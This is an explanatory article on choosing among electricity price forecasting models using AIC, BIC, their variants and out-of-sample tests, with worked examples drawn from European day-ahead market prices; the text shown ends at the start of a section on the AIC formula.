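# Comparing electricity price forecasting models with information criteria (AIC, BIC) and out-of-sample tests

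## What makes an electricity price forecast hard to judge?

Electricity price forecasting means predicting prices in wholesale power markets, where generators sell to retailers, large consumers and traders. Companies use the forecasts to decide what to bid, when to run a power plant or charge a battery, and how much risk to take. In Europe the usual target is the day-ahead price, which a daily auction sets for each delivery period of the following day. Forecasting models range from regressions with five coefficients to large neural networks, and forecasters choose among them using information criteria and out-of-sample tests. Information criteria, chiefly the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), measure how well a model fits the data used to estimate it and add a penalty for complexity. Out-of-sample tests measure how well the model forecasts later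 prices. The two methods can favor different models, and some features of electricity prices cause problems for both.

### The day-ahead auction

Buyers and sellers send their bids to a power exchange the day before delivery, without seeing anyone else's. According to *Day-ahead Market*, a page by the Slovenian exchange BSP SouthPool, bidding closes at 12:00, an algorithm named EUPHEMIA computes prices from the bids and the transmission capacity between zones, and participants get preliminary results at 12:45. For each delivery period, the algorithm finds the price at which supply meets demand, and every successful bidder in a bidding zone (Germany and Luxembourg form one) trades at that price.

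A useful forecast has to be ready before noon, 12 to 36 hours before delivery. The day-ahead auction sets all of the next day's prices at once, as Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a review and benchmark study. Someone predicting tomorrow's 7 p.m. price therefore cannot use tomorrow's 6 p.m. price. The newest prices available are today's, which yesterday's auction set. A year of hourly forecasts has 8,760 errors but covers only 365 auctions, so errors within one day tend to share a cause. For example, if a large plant announces an outage late in the morning, the forecast may be wrong for most of the next day.

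The European day-ahead auction produced 24 hourly prices a day until autumn 2025 and now produces 96 quarter-hourly ones. All European bidding zones switched on 30 September 2025, for delivery the next day, according to *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), a notice from the NEMO Committee, which represents the exchanges. EPEX SPOT, one of the exchanges, explains in *Successful Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC* (2025) that shorter periods match supply and demand more precisely as wind and solar make output more variable. Forecasters now have hourly prices from before the change and quarter-hourly prices from after it, which aren't directly comparable. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri, 2026), a study of ways to select inputs, averages the new prices into hourly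 ones to keep its data from 2020 onwards comparable. This is sensible, but it discards price movements within the hour.

### How the prices behave

Electricity prices follow demand, which varies with the working day, the week and the seasons. Solar power has widened the daily price swings. Gandhi and Burger (2026) of Fraunhofer ISE showed in *66. Energy-Charts Talks* that the average German price in summer 2026 was €37 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at midday and €192 in the evening. A forecast that repeats last week's prices picks up much of this pattern, so a model can track the price curve closely and still improve little on that simple forecast.

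Days with price spikes can decide a comparison between models. On 3 December 2026, during a *Dunkelflaute* (a spell with little wind or sun), the German price reached €994.19 per megawatt-hour. The average for that day was €558.05, the highest since autumn 2022, as Enkhardt (2026) reported in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*. The average over 2025 was €89.32, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's network regulator. If a model had forecast €150 for the peak period, its error would have been about €844. The square of that error is as large as the combined squared errors of more than 7,000 periods in which the forecast missed by €10.

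Prices also fall below zero, typically when inflexible plants keep running while wind and solar output is high and demand is low. Germany had 69 such hours in 2022 and 301 in 2023, according to the regulator's data platform, SMARD. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counted 573 in 2025. On 1 May 2026 the German price fell to −€499.99 per MWh, more than €700 below that evening's peak, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Power prices Serbian SEEPEX exchange plunge EUR 45.5 per MWh under zero*. The auction's lower limit was then −€500. Very low prices on two days within a month triggered an automatic rule that lowered the limit to −€600, according to the NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026), so the range of possible prices changed partway through the year.

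Forecasters used to reduce the effect of price spikes by taking logarithms, but this doesn't work when prices are zero or negative. Many now use the area hyperbolic sine, $\operatorname{asinh}(x)=\ln(x+\sqrt{x^2+1})$, instead. Grivas and colleagues apply it after subtracting the median price and dividing by a measure of spread. A price 20 units of spread above the median becomes 3.7, and one 10 units below becomes −3.0.

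How much these difficulties matter depends on the market. In the five markets that Lago and colleagues studied, with data from 2011 to 2018, Nordic prices were always positive and rarely spiked. Prices in the Chicago area were also always positive but spiked often. Belgium and France had frequent spikes and negative prices, while Germany had the most negative prices and fewer spikes. A model's success in the Nordic market is therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast Belgian prices.

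Shifts in the overall price level are the hardest feature to deal with. Amprion's *Market Report 2022/23*, by a German grid operator, puts the average price at around €30 in 2020 and €97 in 2021. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe lost much of its gas supply, the average was €235.45, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2023). A year later it was back to €95.18. Gandhi and Burger found another jump in the German average, from €87 between 1 September and 23 November 2025 to €178 in the same period of 2026, as gas rose from €33 to €84. The relation between prices and weather changed as well. An extra gigawatt of wind and solar power lowered the price by about €2.50 in autumn 2025 and by €5 in autumn 2026. A forecaster who used the 2025 estimate in 2026 would have understated the effect by about half.

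### The models

The workhorse is the ARX model, a linear regression of the price on its own past values and on outside variables (the letters stand for autoregressive with exogenous inputs). A small one for hour $h$ of day $d$ is

$$p_{d,h}=\beta_0+\beta_1 p_{d-1,h}+\beta_2 p_{d-7,h}+\beta_3 L_{d,h}+\beta_4 W_{d,h}+\varepsilon_{d,h}.$$

Here $p_{d-1,h}$ and $p_{d-7,h}$ are the prices for the same hour one day and one week earlier, $L$ is forecast demand, $W$ is forecast wind and solar output, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the price that the inputs don't explain. If $\beta_4$ is −2.5, each extra gigawatt of forecast wind or solar output lowers the price forecast by €2.50. An ARMAX model adds past errors to the inputs, so part of yesterday's error carries over into today's forecast.

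LEAR, the Lasso Estimated AutoRegressive model, is an ARX model on a much larger scale. The version of Lago and colleagues has 247 candidate inputs for every hour: all 24 prices from each of four earlier days, 144 values of two outside variables, and seven markers for the day of the week. The lasso chooses the coefficients $\theta_i$ that minimise

$$\text{sum of squared errors}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{247}|\theta_i| ,$$

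and this penalty on size sets many of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer inputs in the model.

A time-varying parameter model keeps the regression but lets its coefficients change over time, usually by assuming that today's coefficient equals yesterday's plus a small random step. The forecaster must also estimate how large those steps tend to be. As they get larger, the model goes from being close to an ordinary ARX to being able to fit almost any series.

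Markov regime-switching models allow for jumps instead. The price switches at random, with fixed probabilities, between a few states, such as a calm one and a spiky one. Each state has its own coefficients. The forecaster can't observe the state directly and has to infer from the prices how likely each one is.

Volatility models describe how uncertain the price is. In the most common one, GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), the variance of the error follows $\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\gamma\sigma_{t-1}^2$, so a large forecast error yesterday widens today's forecast range but may hardly change the central forecast.

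Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions whose weights are fitted to past data. They can capture interactions that nobody specified, such as wind mattering more when gas is expensive. The benchmark network of Lago and colleagues is fairly plain and uses almost the same candidate inputs as their LEAR model.

A specification is one fully described model: its inputs, functional form, error distribution and estimation method. Replacing a normal error distribution with a heavier-tailed one makes a new specification even if the inputs stay the same, so the number of candidates grows fast. When Lago and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons, it was still unclear which family of models was best. Researchers with a new statistical method tended to test it against simple machine-learning models, and those with a new machine-learning method against simple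 statistical ones. Both groups reported that their new methods performed better.

### Fit and forecast

The model that best fits past prices may not give the best forecasts. In an invented example, a forecaster wants to predict the 7 p.m. price and has six days of data. The small model forecasts the average of those six prices, €87. The larger model also uses whether the date is odd or even, so it forecasts the average for each group, €82 for odd dates and €92 for even ones. The larger model fits the six prices better, even though the date has no bearing on the price.

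| Day | Price (€/MWh) | Error, small model | Error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 78 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 86 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 92 | 5 | 0 |
| *Mean, days 1–6* | | *5* | *2* |
| 7 | 95 | 8 | 13 |
| 8 | 81 | 6 | 11 |
| 9 | 80 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| *Mean, days 7–10* | | *6* | *7* |

The extra input cuts the error on the first six days from €5 to €2 but raises it on the next four from €6 to €7. Even dates happened to be expensive in the first week, and the model overfitted because the added coefficient reflected that coincidence. Errors on days 1 to 6 are in-sample because those days were used to estimate the models. Errors on days 7 to 10 are out-of-sample, provided that the forecaster used those days neither to estimate the models nor to choose between them. If the forecaster had tried fifty models on days 7 to 10 and kept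 the one with the lowest error, that error would also understate the model's error on new days.

Part of this result is guaranteed. Adding an input to a model fitted by least squares can never raise the in-sample sum of squared errors, which here falls from 190 to 40. A similar guarantee holds for the likelihood, which is the probability density that a model with given parameters assigns to the observed data. For example, if a model describes tomorrow's price as normally distributed around €90 with a standard deviation of €10, the density at €95 is about eighty times the density at €120. Multiplying such densities over all the days, each conditional on the days before, gives the likelihood of the whole series. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make this likelihood as large as possible. Adding a parameter widens the choice, so the maximum cannot go down.

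Real cases can be much worse than the invented one. Lago and colleagues describe a study in which a new neural network beat older ones. The new model and some simple benchmarks had errors of about 6 on the training data and between 9 and 12 on the test data. One of the older networks had an error of 2 on the training data and 20 on the test data. Lago and colleagues took this as a clear sign that its users had overfitted it, so the comparison can't be used to judge the older design.

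A change in the market, as well as overfitting, can make a model's error larger on new data than on its training data. Gandhi and Burger's model, built to explain daily German prices, has a mean absolute error of €8 on its training data since 2020. When they trained it only on data up to 2025 and predicted 2026, the error was €15. The two errors come from separate fits, and gas prices rose steeply during 2026, so some of the difference probably comes from the change in the market.

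Forecasters respond to change by choosing which data they estimate their models on. The calibration window is the stretch of past data used for each estimate, and recalibration means estimating again as new prices arrive, usually every day. Lago and colleagues give the example of a Nordic forecast for 15 February 2017. With a 104-week window and daily recalibration, the model uses data from 18 February 2015 to 14 February 2017. With a 52-week window and no recalibration, in a test that starts on 27 December 2016, the data end on 26 December and get older with each day of the test. A longer window gives steadier estimates but takes longer to drop outdated conditions. Lago and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which averaging forecasts from windows of a few months and of about two years beat even the single window that turned out best in hindsight.

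Recalibration also makes it unclear what is being judged, because an out-of-sample error scores the whole procedure of repeated estimation, while an information criterion scores one fit at a time. Grivas and colleagues used a rolling 731-day window to forecast prices for the 1,461 days from 2022 to 2025. They estimated each method separately for each hour of each day, which makes more than 35,000 sets of estimates per method in a single market. The first of these were based on prices from 2020 and 2021, which were far lower than the crisis prices of 2022 they were used to forecast.

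A forecaster can estimate every candidate model on all the data and penalize each for its complexity, as AIC and BIC do. This is quick, but it depends on the assumed error distribution and on a count of parameters, and it is far from obvious what to count in a neural network or a regression with drifting coefficients. The forecaster can instead set later days aside and score the forecasts for them. That works for any model that produces a numerical forecast, but it leaves less data for estimation, and the result may depend on which days were set aside. The loss of data is a serious problem for quarter-hour prices. The European series was only fourteen months old in early December 2026, and Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least a year, which would leave about two months of prices for the first calibration.

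## What do AIC and BIC measure?

For a model with $k$ parameters, $n$ observations and maximised likelihood $\hat L$, the two criteria are

$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln\hat L+2k,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln\hat L+k\ln n .$$

Lower AIC and BIC values are better, and only the difference between two models' values is meaningful. Each parameter adds a penalty of 2 to AIC and $\ln n$ to BIC, which is 6.6 for two years of daily data. The formulas are similar, but AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same process, while BIC approximates how probable the observed data are under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.

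### Deriving AIC

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in 1973. Maximum likelihood estimates a model's parameters but takes the model's form as given. According to the review *The Akaike information criterion* (2019), Akaike's idea was to include the choice of form in the same procedure.

The derivation begins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If prices follow an unknown density $p$ and a model gives the density $q$, the divergence is

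$$D(p\,\|\,q)=E[\ln p(y)]-E[\ln q(y)],$$

where both averages run over new prices $y$ from the true process. It is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. For example, if the true distribution is normal around €90 with a standard deviation of €10, and the model puts the centre at €95 with the same spread, the divergence is 0.125.

The first term is the same for every model, so a comparison needs only the second, $E[\ln q(y)]$. This is the expected log score, the average logarithm of the density that the model gives to the price that occurs. A forecaster can't calculate it without knowing $p$. The obvious substitute is the average log density of the observed prices, which is the log-likelihood divided by $n$. This average is too high for a fitted model because its parameters were estimated from the same prices.

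In the earlier six-day example, the small model forecast the average of the six prices, €87. Suppose that the true mean is €85. The squared errors on those six days add up to 190 around €87 and 214 around €85, so fitting the average lowered the sum by 24 compared with using the true mean. On six new days, forecasting €87 instead of €85 would raise the expected sum by $6\times2^2$, which is also 24.

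Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, derive the general result by expanding the log-likelihood around its peak. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\hat\theta$ the estimates, and $J$ the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves per observation. With $Q=n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}J(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$,

$$\tfrac1n\ln L(\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac1n\ln L(\theta^*)+\tfrac{Q}{2n},\qquad E[\ln q_{\hat\theta}(y)]\approx E[\ln q_{\theta^*}(y)]-\tfrac{Q}{2n}.$$

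Compared with the parameters that would best predict new data, the fitted parameters give an average log-likelihood that is $Q/2n$ higher on the observed data and $Q/2n$ lower on new data. In large samples, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $k$. The total log-likelihood on the observed data is therefore too high by about $k$ as an estimate of fit to new data. Subtracting $k$ and multiplying by −2 gives AIC.

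The bias equals $k$ only if the model is well-specified and regular. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true process. A model is regular, roughly, if its likelihood is smooth, the data can determine every parameter, and no parameter's true value lies on the edge of its permitted range.

Akaike's own argument was looser. De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, calls the 1973 article an "ideas paper", with expansions that lack precise conditions. Akaike and his students later published a rigorous version. The original argument does cover models that are slightly wrong, by an amount comparable to the estimation error. In one of the article's two numerical examples, AIC chose an autoregression with 65 lags for data on which Whittle had chosen 4 lags using a series of likelihood-ratio tests. Akaike took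 this as a warning against successive tests, but the comparison used no new data, so it is unclear which model predicted better.

### Deriving BIC

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, treated the choice of model as a Bayesian problem. A prior density $\pi(\theta)$ describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The marginal likelihood is the average likelihood over that prior:

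$$p(\text{data}\mid\text{model})=\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

If all the candidate models are equally probable before we see the data, the one with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable afterwards. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the model's prior. A large model can fit very well at its best parameter values and still have a low average, because most of the values its prior allows fit badly.

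The integral is usually hard to calculate, but in a large sample nearly all of it comes from the region around the peak. There the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic with curvature matrix $B$, and the integral works out as

$$\ln p(\text{data}\mid\text{model})\approx\ln\hat L+\ln\pi(\hat\theta)+\tfrac k2\ln 2\pi-\tfrac12\ln\det B .$$

The curvature grows in proportion to the sample size, so $B\approx nB_0$ and $\det B\approx n^k\det B_0$. The last term therefore contains $-\tfrac k2\ln n$. Only this part and $\ln\hat L$ grow with $n$, so dropping everything else on the right and multiplying by −2 gives BIC. Intuitively, four times as much data halves the range of values that fit well for each coefficient, so that range contains half as much of the prior probability.

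Schwarz pointed out that the remaining terms don't depend on the prior, which makes BIC valid in large samples even for people who don't use Bayesian methods. The prior can still matter a good deal in a sample of ordinary size. The terms BIC drops cancel when the prior is about as informative as a single observation. One day's price gives almost no information about twenty coefficients, so using BIC amounts to assuming almost no prior knowledge of their size.

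### An example with 730 days

For a regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance, $-2\ln\hat L$ equals $n\ln(\text{residual variance})$ plus a constant that is the same for every model. The residual variance here is the sum of squared errors divided by $n$.

Take two invented ARX models for the 7 p.m. price, fitted to the same 730 days. Model A has 8 parameters and a residual variance of 0.0400. Model B keeps all of A's inputs and adds more, for 20 parameters and a residual variance of 0.0385. (Variances this small come from transformed prices, and both models use the same transformation.)

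| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| $n\ln(\text{variance})$ | −2,349.8 | −2,377.7 | −27.9 |
| AIC | −2,333.8 | −2,337.7 | −3.9 |
| BIC | −2,297.0 | −2,245.8 | +51.2 |

AIC prefers B by about 3.9, and BIC prefers A by about 51.

Model B improves the fit by 27.9. Twelve useless parameters would improve it by 12 on average, so the estimated real contribution of the extra inputs is about 15.9. Errors in estimating their coefficients will worsen the fit to new data by about 12, which leaves B's AIC advantage of 3.9. Spread over 730 days, this amounts to 0.0027 per day in expected log score, or a forecast error variance about half a percent lower. The 3.9 is also a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation of roughly 9 by the usual large-sample approximation. The AIC difference is therefore weak evidence for B, and a forecaster who chose A would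 probably do almost as well.

BIC's margin of 51.2 looks overwhelming by comparison. Taken at face value, it means that the data are about 130 billion times as probable under A as under B. Yet if the extra inputs were all irrelevant, a gain in fit of 27.9 or more would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The two figures are compatible because BIC's prior allows the twelve extra coefficients to be very large, and the data rule out nearly all of those values. If the forecaster had instead expected small coefficients, with a prior that peaks at zero and carries as much information as 100 days of data, the marginal likelihoods of A and B would be about equal. BIC's margin is therefore strong evidence for A only if the forecaster's prior really is as vague as BIC's.

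### Variants for small samples and wrong models

The "about $k$" in AIC's derivation is a large-sample result. For linear regression with normal errors, Hurvich and Tsai derived a correction for smaller samples, which Zhang and colleagues give as

$$\text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

In the 730-day example, the small-sample correction in AICc adds 0.2 to model A's score and 1.2 to model B's, so B's lead shrinks to 2.9. With only 60 days of data, it would add 2.8 and 21.5, which is enough to change many model choices. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, give a formula with $k+1$ in place of $k$ because their $k$ leaves out the error variance. Either convention works if the forecaster uses it throughout.

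The Hannan–Quinn criterion has a penalty of $2ck\ln\ln n$, where $c$ is any constant above 1. Hannan and Quinn designed it for choosing the number of lags in an autoregression. They wanted the smallest penalty that would still make the chosen number reach the true number and stay there as the data accumulate. At $n=730$ and with $c$ just above 1, the penalty is about 3.8 per parameter, and model A scores better by about 17.

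Takeuchi's criterion drops the assumption that the model is well-specified. It replaces $k$ with a quantity that the forecaster estimates from the data:

$$\text{TIC}=-2\ln\hat L+2\,\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}J).$$

$V$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and $J$ measures how much the slope of the log density varies between observations. If the model is correct, the two matrices are equal in large samples and the trace is $k$, but the trace can be quite different if the model is wrong. For example, if we fit only a mean and a variance and assume normal errors, the trace is $1+(\kappa-1)/2$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the actual errors, a measure of how heavy their tails are. Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, so the trace is 2, the number of parameters. A few price spikes can easily raise the kurtosis to 9, which makes the trace 5.

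Much of that excess cancels when two models share the same heavy-tailed errors, but not for the coefficient of an input that takes extreme values on the same days as the largest errors, as wind output may do during a *Dunkelflaute*. AIC's penalty for such an input is too small. Ding and colleagues report that practitioners still rarely use Takeuchi's criterion because it is laborious to compute.

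### Efficiency and consistency

Statisticians judge selection criteria by two large-sample properties. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it picks the smallest correct model approaches one as $n$ grows. It is efficient if the model it picks forecasts about as well as the best candidate. In symbols, efficiency requires

$$\frac{\mathcal L(\text{chosen model})}{\min_m \mathcal L(m)}\to 1,$$

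where $\mathcal L$ is the expected squared error on new data minus the noise variance that no model can remove. The subtraction makes this a demanding standard. If the noise variance is 0.0400, the best candidate's error is 0.0401 and the chosen model's is 0.0402, the two look almost identical, but the chosen model has twice the avoidable error.

When one of the candidates is correct, BIC is consistent and efficient, but AIC is neither if a larger candidate contains the correct one as a special case. Adding a needless parameter improves the fit by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however large the sample. This improvement exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time. With a sample of 730 days, it exceeds BIC's penalty about 1% of the time, and this rate falls as the sample grows.

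If instead no candidate is correct and larger models keep getting closer to the truth, AIC is efficient but BIC isn't, because its heavier penalty keeps out inputs with small but real effects. These results assume that the process generating the data doesn't change, and the proofs often require the number of parameters to be small compared with $\sqrt n$. With 730 days of data, $\sqrt n$ is about 27, but the LEAR model described earlier has 247 candidate inputs for each hour.

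Ding and colleagues simulated both situations with series of 500 observations and autoregressions of up to 15 lags. Their efficiency score is the best candidate's avoidable error divided by the chosen model's, so a perfect score is 1. They also tested the bridge criterion, which penalises each added lag heavily in small models, as BIC does, and less heavily in larger ones.

| True process | AIC | BIC | Bridge | Average lags, AIC | Average lags, BIC |
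|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 3 lags | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Moving average (no candidate correct) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 9.34 | 5.39 |
| Autoregression, 10 lags | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 6.99 | 4.02 |

The last row is the most useful for electricity prices. The correct model was among the candidates, but AIC still chose better forecasting models because 500 observations were too few to estimate ten lags well. A correct but large model can therefore be as unattainable in practice as one missing from the candidates. Day-ahead prices depend on plant outages, fuel costs and the weather in neighbouring countries, and no small regression captures them all. If the price process were stable, this would favour AIC for forecasting.

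Most evidence in favour of BIC concerns how well it identifies the true inputs. Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, simulated regressions with 6 or 50 candidate inputs and between 50 and 6,400 observations. A thorough search using BIC identified exactly the right inputs most often and included the fewest false ones. However, the true model was always among the candidates, every real input had the same coefficient, and these results don't measure forecast error. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regressions in which BIC almost certainly picks the smaller model in large samples even though the larger one predicts better.

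*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) proves that no criterion can be both consistent, as BIC is, and minimax-rate optimal, as AIC is. A criterion is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error, over all the true processes under consideration, shrinks as fast as any method allows. The two properties conflict because consistency requires the penalty per parameter to grow without limit as the sample grows, while minimax-rate optimality requires it to stay bounded.

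AIC and BIC can disagree about a coefficient of moderate size, such as one whose true value is two standard errors from zero. In units of squared standard error, omitting this coefficient gives a squared error of 4, while estimating it gives an expected squared error of 1. With 730 days of data, BIC omits it about seven times in ten and AIC about three times in ten. BIC's threshold rises as the sample grows, so it tends to omit some coefficients even when the error from omitting them is an increasingly large multiple of the error from estimating them.

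A weaker combination is possible. The bridge criterion is efficient whether or not a candidate is correct, and consistent if one is correct. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) describes a method that uses the data to choose between AIC and BIC and is efficient in both situations. The usual advice to use BIC when a small true model exists and AIC otherwise is only a rough guide. In a study of regression with a single input, Yang found it "far from being accurate".

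### The link to cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, scores the prediction for the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. In the six-day example, the average without day 1 is €88 instead of €87, so the error for that day rises from €5 to €6.

In 1977 Stone showed that choosing models by leave-one-out cross-validation is equivalent to using AIC in large samples, under regularity conditions that Zhang and colleagues also state. The two methods agree because removing observation $i$ shifts the estimates by about $-V^{-1}g_i/n$, where $g_i$ is the slope of that observation's log density. This shift lowers the observation's log density by about $g_i^{\top}V^{-1}g_i/n$. Adding up these decreases over all observations gives $\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}J)$, which is Takeuchi's penalty before doubling and equals $k$ if the model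 is correct. De Leeuw considers cross-validation by far the most natural justification for AIC.

The link also shows that AIC considers only a narrow kind of new data. Leaving out a day in August 2022 means predicting it from a sample that includes the days before and after it. That is much easier than predicting the crisis prices of 2022 with only the data available in 2021.

Tests that move forward through time can behave more like BIC. Suppose a forecaster re-estimates a regression every day on all the data so far and adds up the squared errors of the next-day forecasts. Estimating $k$ coefficients from $t$ days of data adds about $k/t$ times the noise variance to the expected squared error. Over $n$ days, these additions sum to about $k\ln n$ times the noise variance, which matches BIC's penalty. Ding and colleagues note that the model choice resembles AIC's instead if the forecaster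 counts only errors near the end of the sample. An out-of-sample test therefore also penalizes complexity, by an amount that depends on how much data the model has when the test begins.

### What the criteria take for granted

AIC divided by $-2n$ estimates the expected log score of the fitted model's whole predictive density on new data from the process that generated the sample. It doesn't estimate the absolute error in euros. Suppose that forecast errors have a standard deviation of €10 on half of the days and €30 on the other half. One model uses the correct standard deviation for each day, and another uses the same one every day. If both forecast the same prices, their absolute errors are identical, but over 730 days the first model's AIC is about 370 lower, before the penalty for any extra parameters.

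Whether AIC and BIC are a good guide to forecasts depends on several assumptions, which electricity prices often strain:

- The models describe the same prices, on the same scale and over the same days.
- The forecaster compares a fairly short list of models. Neither penalty allows for a search through thousands of combinations of inputs.
- The relation between prices and inputs is the same in the forecast period as in the sample.
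- The model has a fixed number of free parameters, which maximum likelihood estimates without further restriction. Drifting coefficients and neural network weights don't fit this description well.
- The likelihood has a regular peak. In a regime-switching model, if the two states have the same coefficients, the data can't determine the switching probabilities.
- The assumed error distribution is close to the true one, including its tails and any changes in its spread.
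- The number of observations is clear. For a year of hourly prices, BIC's charge per parameter is 9.1 if the forecaster counts hours and 5.9 if the forecaster counts auctions.

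## When can the AIC or BIC values of two price models be compared?

Two models' AIC values can be compared only if both likelihoods are probability densities for the same prices, in the same units and over the same days. Comparing BIC values also requires counting observations the same way for both models. Software rarely warns when these conditions fail, and the resulting errors can reach thousands of points, far more than the AIC difference of 3.9 in the earlier 730-day example.

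### The same response variable

A density is a probability per unit of price, so its value depends on the unit. If a forecaster switches from euros per megawatt-hour to cents per kilowatt-hour, every price becomes ten times smaller and every density ten times higher. Over 730 days, AIC falls by $2\times730\times\ln 10$, or 3,362 points, although the forecasts are the same.

Taking logarithms also changes the unit, by a different amount each day. If a model describes a transformed price $z=g(p)$ with density $f(z)$, the density it implies for the price itself is $f(g(p))\,|g'(p)|$. Taking logs, adding up the days and multiplying by −2 gives

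$$\text{AIC}_{\text{price}}=\text{AIC}_{\text{transformed}}-2\sum_t\ln|g'(p_t)| .$$

For log prices, $g'(p)=1/p$, so the correction adds twice the sum of the log prices to both the AIC and the BIC. With 730 days and a mean log price of 4 (a typical price of about €55), it adds 5,840 points.

In this invented example, both models have the same number of parameters:

| | Model of log prices | Model of prices |
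|---|---|---|
| Residual variance | 0.0400 | 100 |
| $n\ln(\text{variance})$ | −2,349.8 | 3,361.8 |
| Correction | +5,840.0 | 0 |
| Comparable value | 3,490.2 | 3,361.8 |

Without the correction, the log model seems to win by about 5,712 points. With it, the log model loses by 128.

Dropping the zero and negative prices that rule out a log model would leave the candidates with different data. The asinh transformation avoids this. With $x=(p-a)/b$, where $a$ is the median price and $b$ a measure of spread, the derivative of $\operatorname{asinh}(x)$ with respect to the price is $1/(b\sqrt{1+x^2})$, so

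$$\text{AIC}_{\text{price}}=\text{AIC}_{\text{asinh}}+2n\ln b+\sum_t\ln(1+x_t^2).$$

If $b$ is €30, a day at the median price adds 6.8 points and a day when the price is €600 higher adds 12.8. Far from the median, the daily term approaches $2\ln|p-a|$, much like the correction for logs.

Grivas and colleagues set $b$ to the median absolute deviation, rescaled to match the standard deviation of normal data. The correction cancels if every candidate uses the same $a$ and $b$, but not if one uses untransformed prices. Omitting only the $2n\ln b$ term would then shift the comparison by 4,966 points. Strictly, $a$ and $b$ are also estimated from the data, but counting them as two more parameters adds only 4 to AIC.

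A model may also give the price a positive probability of being exactly zero. Suppose this probability is 3%, and a rival model with a smooth distribution has a density of 0.004 per euro at zero. Comparing the two numbers directly would be a mistake, because a probability and a density have different units. notstatschat (2025), a statistics blog, discusses the same mistake in comparisons of normal and binomial models. Exchanges quote prices in whole cents, so the forecaster can multiply every density by €0.01 to get a probability, which is 0.00004 for the rival model at zero. The model with the 3% probability then gains 13.2 points on its rival for each zero price, whereas comparing 0.03 directly with 0.004 would have given it only 4.0.

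### The same days

A regression on yesterday's price can use 729 of 730 days, and one that also includes last week's price can use 723. AIC is a sum over days, so leaving out six days changes its value even if they make no difference to the fit. When the error variance is 100, as in the price model above, each day adds about 7.4 points, so the omission makes the second model's AIC 45 points lower (better). With transformed prices and a variance of 0.04, each day contributes −0.4, so the omission makes its AIC 2 points higher.

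The remedy is to begin every model's sample on the same day. By default, each autoregression in the Python library statsmodels drops only as many observations as its longest lag requires. To compare lags of one and seven days, the forecaster sets the `hold_back` option to 7 for both models.

Ng and Perron (2005, *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*) found in simulations that the number of lags selected by AIC and BIC was sensitive to whether all models used the same number of observations and to how the variance and the penalty were calculated.

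Missing inputs can also leave two models fitted to different data, and this is harder to notice. If the wind forecast is missing for ten days, many regression routines drop those days from the models that use wind and keep them in the others. Quarter-hourly prices and their hourly averages are different data too, even when they cover the same days.

AIC or BIC values can't be compared between models estimated on different calibration windows. The log-likelihood of a model estimated on one year of data has roughly half as many terms as that of a model estimated on two. Dividing by the number of days doesn't solve this, because a calm year is easier to fit than a volatile one. The window length therefore has to be chosen on other evidence.

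*Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013), a post on forecaster Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, warns against using the AIC to compare exponential smoothing models with ARIMA models (autoregressions with moving-average errors, often fitted to price changes), because their likelihoods treat the start of the sample differently. Exponential smoothing updates a running estimate of the price level, and its likelihood takes the starting level as given, while the likelihood of a model of price changes takes the first few prices as given. Even equivalent models from the two families therefore get different AIC values.

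The post also rules out comparing a model of price changes with a model of price levels, because differencing loses observations. R's `auto.arima` function uses a separate test to choose how many times to difference the prices, and uses AIC only to choose the numbers of lags. Scoring both models on the same days would make the likelihoods comparable, but AIC's usual penalty isn't reliable for deciding whether a coefficient is exactly 1, as differencing assumes.

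### The same formula

For a regression with normal errors, the full expression is

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln(\text{residual variance})+2k+n(1+\ln 2\pi).$$

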